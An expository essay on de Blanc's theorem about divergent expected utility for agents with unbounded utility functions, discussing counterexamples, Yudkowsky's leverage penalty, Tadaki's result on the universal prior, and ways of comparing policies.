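*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a 2011 post, fails as a counterexample but shows that restricting an agent's hypotheses can keep expected utility finite. Expected utility in its example is at most 3, but only because the agent considers one hand-picked list of functions. A commenter described a function missing from the list. It agrees with the fourth function on the list at every button the agent has already pressed, and returns −k at every other button k. The agent has no evidence against this function, so de Blanc's theorem requires the agent to assign it a positive probability. The post's author conceded the point.

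Another comment suggests rescuing the example by having the agent give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no observation has ruled them out, such as that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. People routinely ignore such hypotheses. But Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so no observation could convince this agent that physics had failed on that date. Excluding such hypotheses also doesn't help an agent with no experience, because "every perception will be 10^(10^100)" is a simple law without exceptions, and before the first observation it is no more contrived than "every perception will be 5".

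The agent could instead keep every computable environment and change the probabilities. The commenter who found the flaw in the counterexample thought de Blanc's theorem was easy to "oversell" because it depends on an odd requirement. A program must compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis without first determining whether the code defines one.

This objection is correct, and a short construction shows how much depends on the requirement. Take de Blanc's one-step case, and let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be a list of all the computable functions that could describe the box of buttons. Give fₙ a weight of

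2^−n / M(n),

where M(n) is the largest value of 1 + |U(fₙ(k))| for any button k up to n, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For any button k, every hypothesis from the kth onward contributes at most 2^−n to the sum before rescaling, so the expected utility of every button is finite. No computable function has zero probability, and utility is still unbounded. The same method works for agents that act over many steps if the kth button becomes the kth computable policy.

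A participant in the 2011 discussion proposed a simpler version, with probabilities of 1/U(n) · 1/2^n. Another replied that the calculation behind U(n) may never halt, while the program that bounds the probabilities must always return a value. This is why these priors are not Solomonoff-like. If a program could list f₁, f₂, f₃, …, it could also calculate M(n), but no program can list all of them, because for any computable list, the function that returns fₙ(n) + 1 at button n is computable and is not on the list.

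Once such a prior gives finite expected utilities, evidence can't make them infinite. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* made the more general point that if probability distributions give finite expected utility, it stays finite when an agent mixes finitely many of them or conditions on an event of positive probability. The commenter was comfortable with unbounded utility as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough.

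The probabilities are hard to justify because, in the construction above, they depend on what the agent wants. An agent that values large numbers on the display must consider them extremely improbable, while an agent that doesn't care about the display can use an ordinary simplicity prior. The two agents could have the same evidence and disagree about what the next button will show solely because their goals differ.

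### The leverage penalty

One version of this idea can be justified without appealing to utility. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky returned to the stranger who offers to save an enormous number of lives for five dollars. A complexity penalty can offset an offer of 10^100 lives, since a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 10^−100. But it can't offset an offer of 10^(10^100) lives, because nobody can plausibly claim that the stranger's story takes 10^100 bits to describe.

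Yudkowsky considered an additional "leverage penalty", which divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a reason for it. If X people exist and at most ten of them can be solely responsible for what happens to all the rest, a randomly chosen person has at most a 10/X chance of being one of the ten. Without an argument like this, the only reason for the penalty would be to keep the sum finite.

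The penalty offsets the number of lives at stake. A hypothesis in which the agent can affect X lives has a weight of about 2^−K/X, and if every life counts for 1, the agent's choice changes utility by at most X under that hypothesis. The weight times the change in utility is then at most 2^−K, and the sum of these products over all hypotheses is finite.

However, the penalty can make an agent impossible to convince. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers, and the person he is talking to still refuses to pay. Overcoming a prior of one in 10^(10^100) takes about 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any brain could receive. Even a spontaneous rearrangement of all the person's neurons would be a more probable explanation for what he saw. The same person later rejects a simple physical theory that fits all the astronomical data, because it implies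 that our descendants could use dark energy to create about 10^(10^100) people.

In less extreme cases, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky estimated that the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived might be responsible for about 10^80 centuries of future life. The leverage penalty for being one of those humans is around 10^−68. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain around a million bits per second.

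Hanson's argument also implies that, after seeing the portal, the person in the story should take the stranger more seriously in proportion to the strength of the evidence, but that the number of lives on offer should make no difference. Yudkowsky found this an odd state of mind, but he saw no better candidate for a prior than one that combines a complexity penalty with a leverage penalty.

The EA Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the broader strategy of being extremely confident that such strangers are lying or mistaken. It presents this as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but concedes that an agent that penalizes large utilities would still be willing to take some long-shot gambles. The leverage penalty, for example, limits how much each hypothesis can contribute, but a hypothesis with a probability of 10^−30 can still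 decide a choice if the more ordinary considerations are evenly balanced.

### Uncomputable utility

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence. He stated that this function is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. However, an uncomputable policy can produce a sequence that no program prints, and the complexity of that sequence is infinite. The claim therefore needs to be restricted to computable policies, which are the only ones discussed below.

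De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this function because no program can certify that a sequence is very complex. If one could, a short program could search for an opening string that guarantees the whole sequence a complexity above a million bits, print it, and then print zeros forever. That sequence would have a complexity above a million bits even though a short program prints it, which is a contradiction.

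The sum may be infinite even where the theorem doesn't apply, so the claim has to be checked for each prior. De Blanc's sample prior gives program i a weight of 2^−i. Writing down the number i takes about log₂ i bits in an ordinary programming language. A program that contains i and the agent's policy can simulate program i interacting with the policy and print the perceptions, so for large i the complexity of the sequence is at most 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of 2^−i · log₂ i over all i is about 0.73, and the constant adds only a finite amount, so De Blanc's claim is true for this prior.

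It is false for the universal prior, which AIXI uses. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that the sum of

K(s) · 2^−K(s)

over all finite binary strings s is infinite. The proof supposes that the sum has a finite value, d. Dividing every term by d then gives a set of weights that add up to 1. A program can approximate these weights from below by finding shorter and shorter programs for each string (apart from finitely many strings, which don't matter). But the universal prior is at least a fixed fraction, 1/c, of any weights that a program can approximate in this way. It follows that

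K(s) · 2^−K(s) / d ≤ c · 2^−K(s),

so K(s) is at most cd for every string. This is impossible, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given number.

Tadaki's theorem also covers any infinite set of strings that a program can list, such as 1, 11, 111 and so on, which makes it easy to apply to agents. Let environment n produce n ones and then zeros forever, whatever the agent does. Adding a fixed amount of code turns a program for the string of n ones into a program for this environment or for its perception sequence, and vice versa. If K is the complexity of the string, the environment therefore contributes at least (K − c) · 2^−(K + c) to the expected utility, for some constant c. These contributions add up to infinity by Tadaki's theorem, and since complexity is never negative, every computable policy has an expected utility of +∞. Putting the agent's history in front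 of the ones changes only the constant.

Taking the logarithm of the complexity doesn't help, because Tadaki's result still holds if log₂ K (rounded down) replaces K as the first factor. Utility has to grow more slowly than any computable function of K. One way is to raise utility by 1 at each of a series of complexity thresholds, spaced so far apart that the environments complex enough to pass the jth have a combined probability below 4^−j. The expected utility is then finite, and utility itself is still unbounded. In practice, though, an agent with this utility function would behave much as if it had a bound, because past the first few thresholds almost nothing it could do would gain it another unit of utility.

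Uncomputability by itself is not a serious objection here, since AIXI is also uncomputable. But nobody has a reason to want what these utility functions reward. An agent that values complexity would prefer a long recording of static to a long and happy life. Someone who values every life equally does not have a utility function that almost stops growing as the number of lives increases.

### Utility about the world

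De Blanc doubted that utility should depend only on perceptions, and had already argued against the idea in a LessWrong post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009). He was responding to the argument that people make decisions using only what is in their minds, so they can choose only between anticipated experiences. On this view, someone who dies to save others must expect great satisfaction in their last moments.

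De Blanc replied that this confuses the mind that does the calculation with the future mind that it predicts. Someone considering a plan predicts a whole future, including other people, and can assign utility to any feature of it. The calculation happens in that person's mind, but its inputs don't have to be their later experiences. A commenter gave an example with two pills. The first cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced that he died. The second lets him die, but you will believe that he recovered and will sometimes have pleasant imaginary conversations with him. Most people would choose the first, although the second promises better experiences.

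This is a good reason to reject the assumption, but rejecting it does not make expected utility converge. Suppose utility is the number of happy people who ever live. For every program that halts, there is a hypothesis in which a genie runs the program, reads its output as a number, and creates that many happy people in a galaxy the agent will never see. Each hypothesis is only a fixed number of bits longer than its program, so the sum diverges for the same reason as in de Blanc's proof, even though the agent perceives the same things in all these worlds.

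The genie could also create something other than people. If utility is any computable, unbounded function of a description of the world, the genie can search for a description whose utility is at least as large as the program's output, then make that world real. De Blanc thought his argument might extend to a larger class of utility functions, and the genie example is an informal sketch of how it could.

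The change makes the problem worse for an agent with ordinary sensors. If the set of possible perceptions is finite, every computable utility function of the perception sequence is bounded. But a function that counts happy people is still unbounded, because there is no limit to how many might live out of the agent's sight.

Some commenters on both LessWrong posts doubted that it matters whether a utility function is about the world or about perceptions. They argued that an agent learns about the world only through its perceptions, so it could replace a utility function about the world with one that assigns each perception sequence the expected utility of the world given that sequence. But in the genie example this expectation is already infinite, because the agent's perceptions carry no information about the size of the distant population. The replacement would therefore not meet de Blanc's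 definition of a utility function, which requires a real number for each sequence.

### Comparing policies by their differences

If two policies both have infinite expected utility, one of them may still be better. Petrograd always pays one unit more than St. Petersburg, so the expected difference between them is exactly 1. An agent could compare any two policies p and p′ in this way, by calculating

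Σ P(q | history) · [U(W(p, q)) − U(W(p′, q))],

where the sum again runs over the environments q. The environments in de Blanc's proof ignore the agent's actions, so each of them now contributes zero.

But the sum is still undefined if some environments reward only one of the two policies' actions. Suppose p begins with action 0 and p′ with action 739, and some genies reward only 0 while others reward only 739.

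For every genie that rewards 0, there is another that runs the same program and rewards 739, and the agent has no evidence about which action a genie would prefer. Even so, the two groups cancel out only if their probabilities are exactly equal. If the reward is 10^(10^10) and the probabilities are around 10^−31, a relative difference of one part in 10^1000 still leaves a term of about 10^9,999,998,969.

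The universal prior gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If specifying 739 takes ten more bits than specifying 0, the genie that rewards 0 is about a thousand times as probable as the matching genie that rewards 739. Every such pair then favors 0, and the agent chooses 0 because its description is shorter.

Even this strange preference depends on how we pair the genies. We could instead pair each genie that pays m for action 0 with one that pays 2^m for action 739. Specifying the larger payment takes only a fixed amount of extra code, which divides the probability by a constant. When m is large, the larger payment outweighs that constant, so every pair favors action 739. The prior and the utility function do not determine which pairing is correct.

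A more cautious agent could prefer one policy to another only when the first does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This rule ranks Petrograd above St. Petersburg without calculating expected utilities. But it is almost useless for an agent that considers every computable environment. If two policies could ever act differently while the agent's utility is still undecided, some environment rewards the first and another rewards the second, so the rule prefers neither.

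Comparing differences works much better with a leverage penalty, and the penalty also needs the agent to compare differences. Hanson's argument makes it improbable that the agent can affect a vast number of people, but not that so many people exist. If a distant galaxy contains 10^(10^100) happy people whom the agent can't affect, the hypothesis gets no leverage penalty, and such hypotheses still make the total expected utility infinite. They cancel out when the agent compares differences, and the penalty then reduces the weight of the genies that respond to actions. If the agent divides the weight of every environment by the largest difference its choice of policy could make there (when this is more than 1), each term is at most 2^−K in absolute value, and the sum converges in every order.

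This combination still excludes some simple environments. Suppose utility is the first perception, read as a number, and the environment returns the agent's first action as its first perception. The agent can then give itself any utility by choosing that number as its first action. The penalty has no largest difference in utility to divide by, so it reduces the environment's probability to zero, even though the environment's program is one of the shortest there is.
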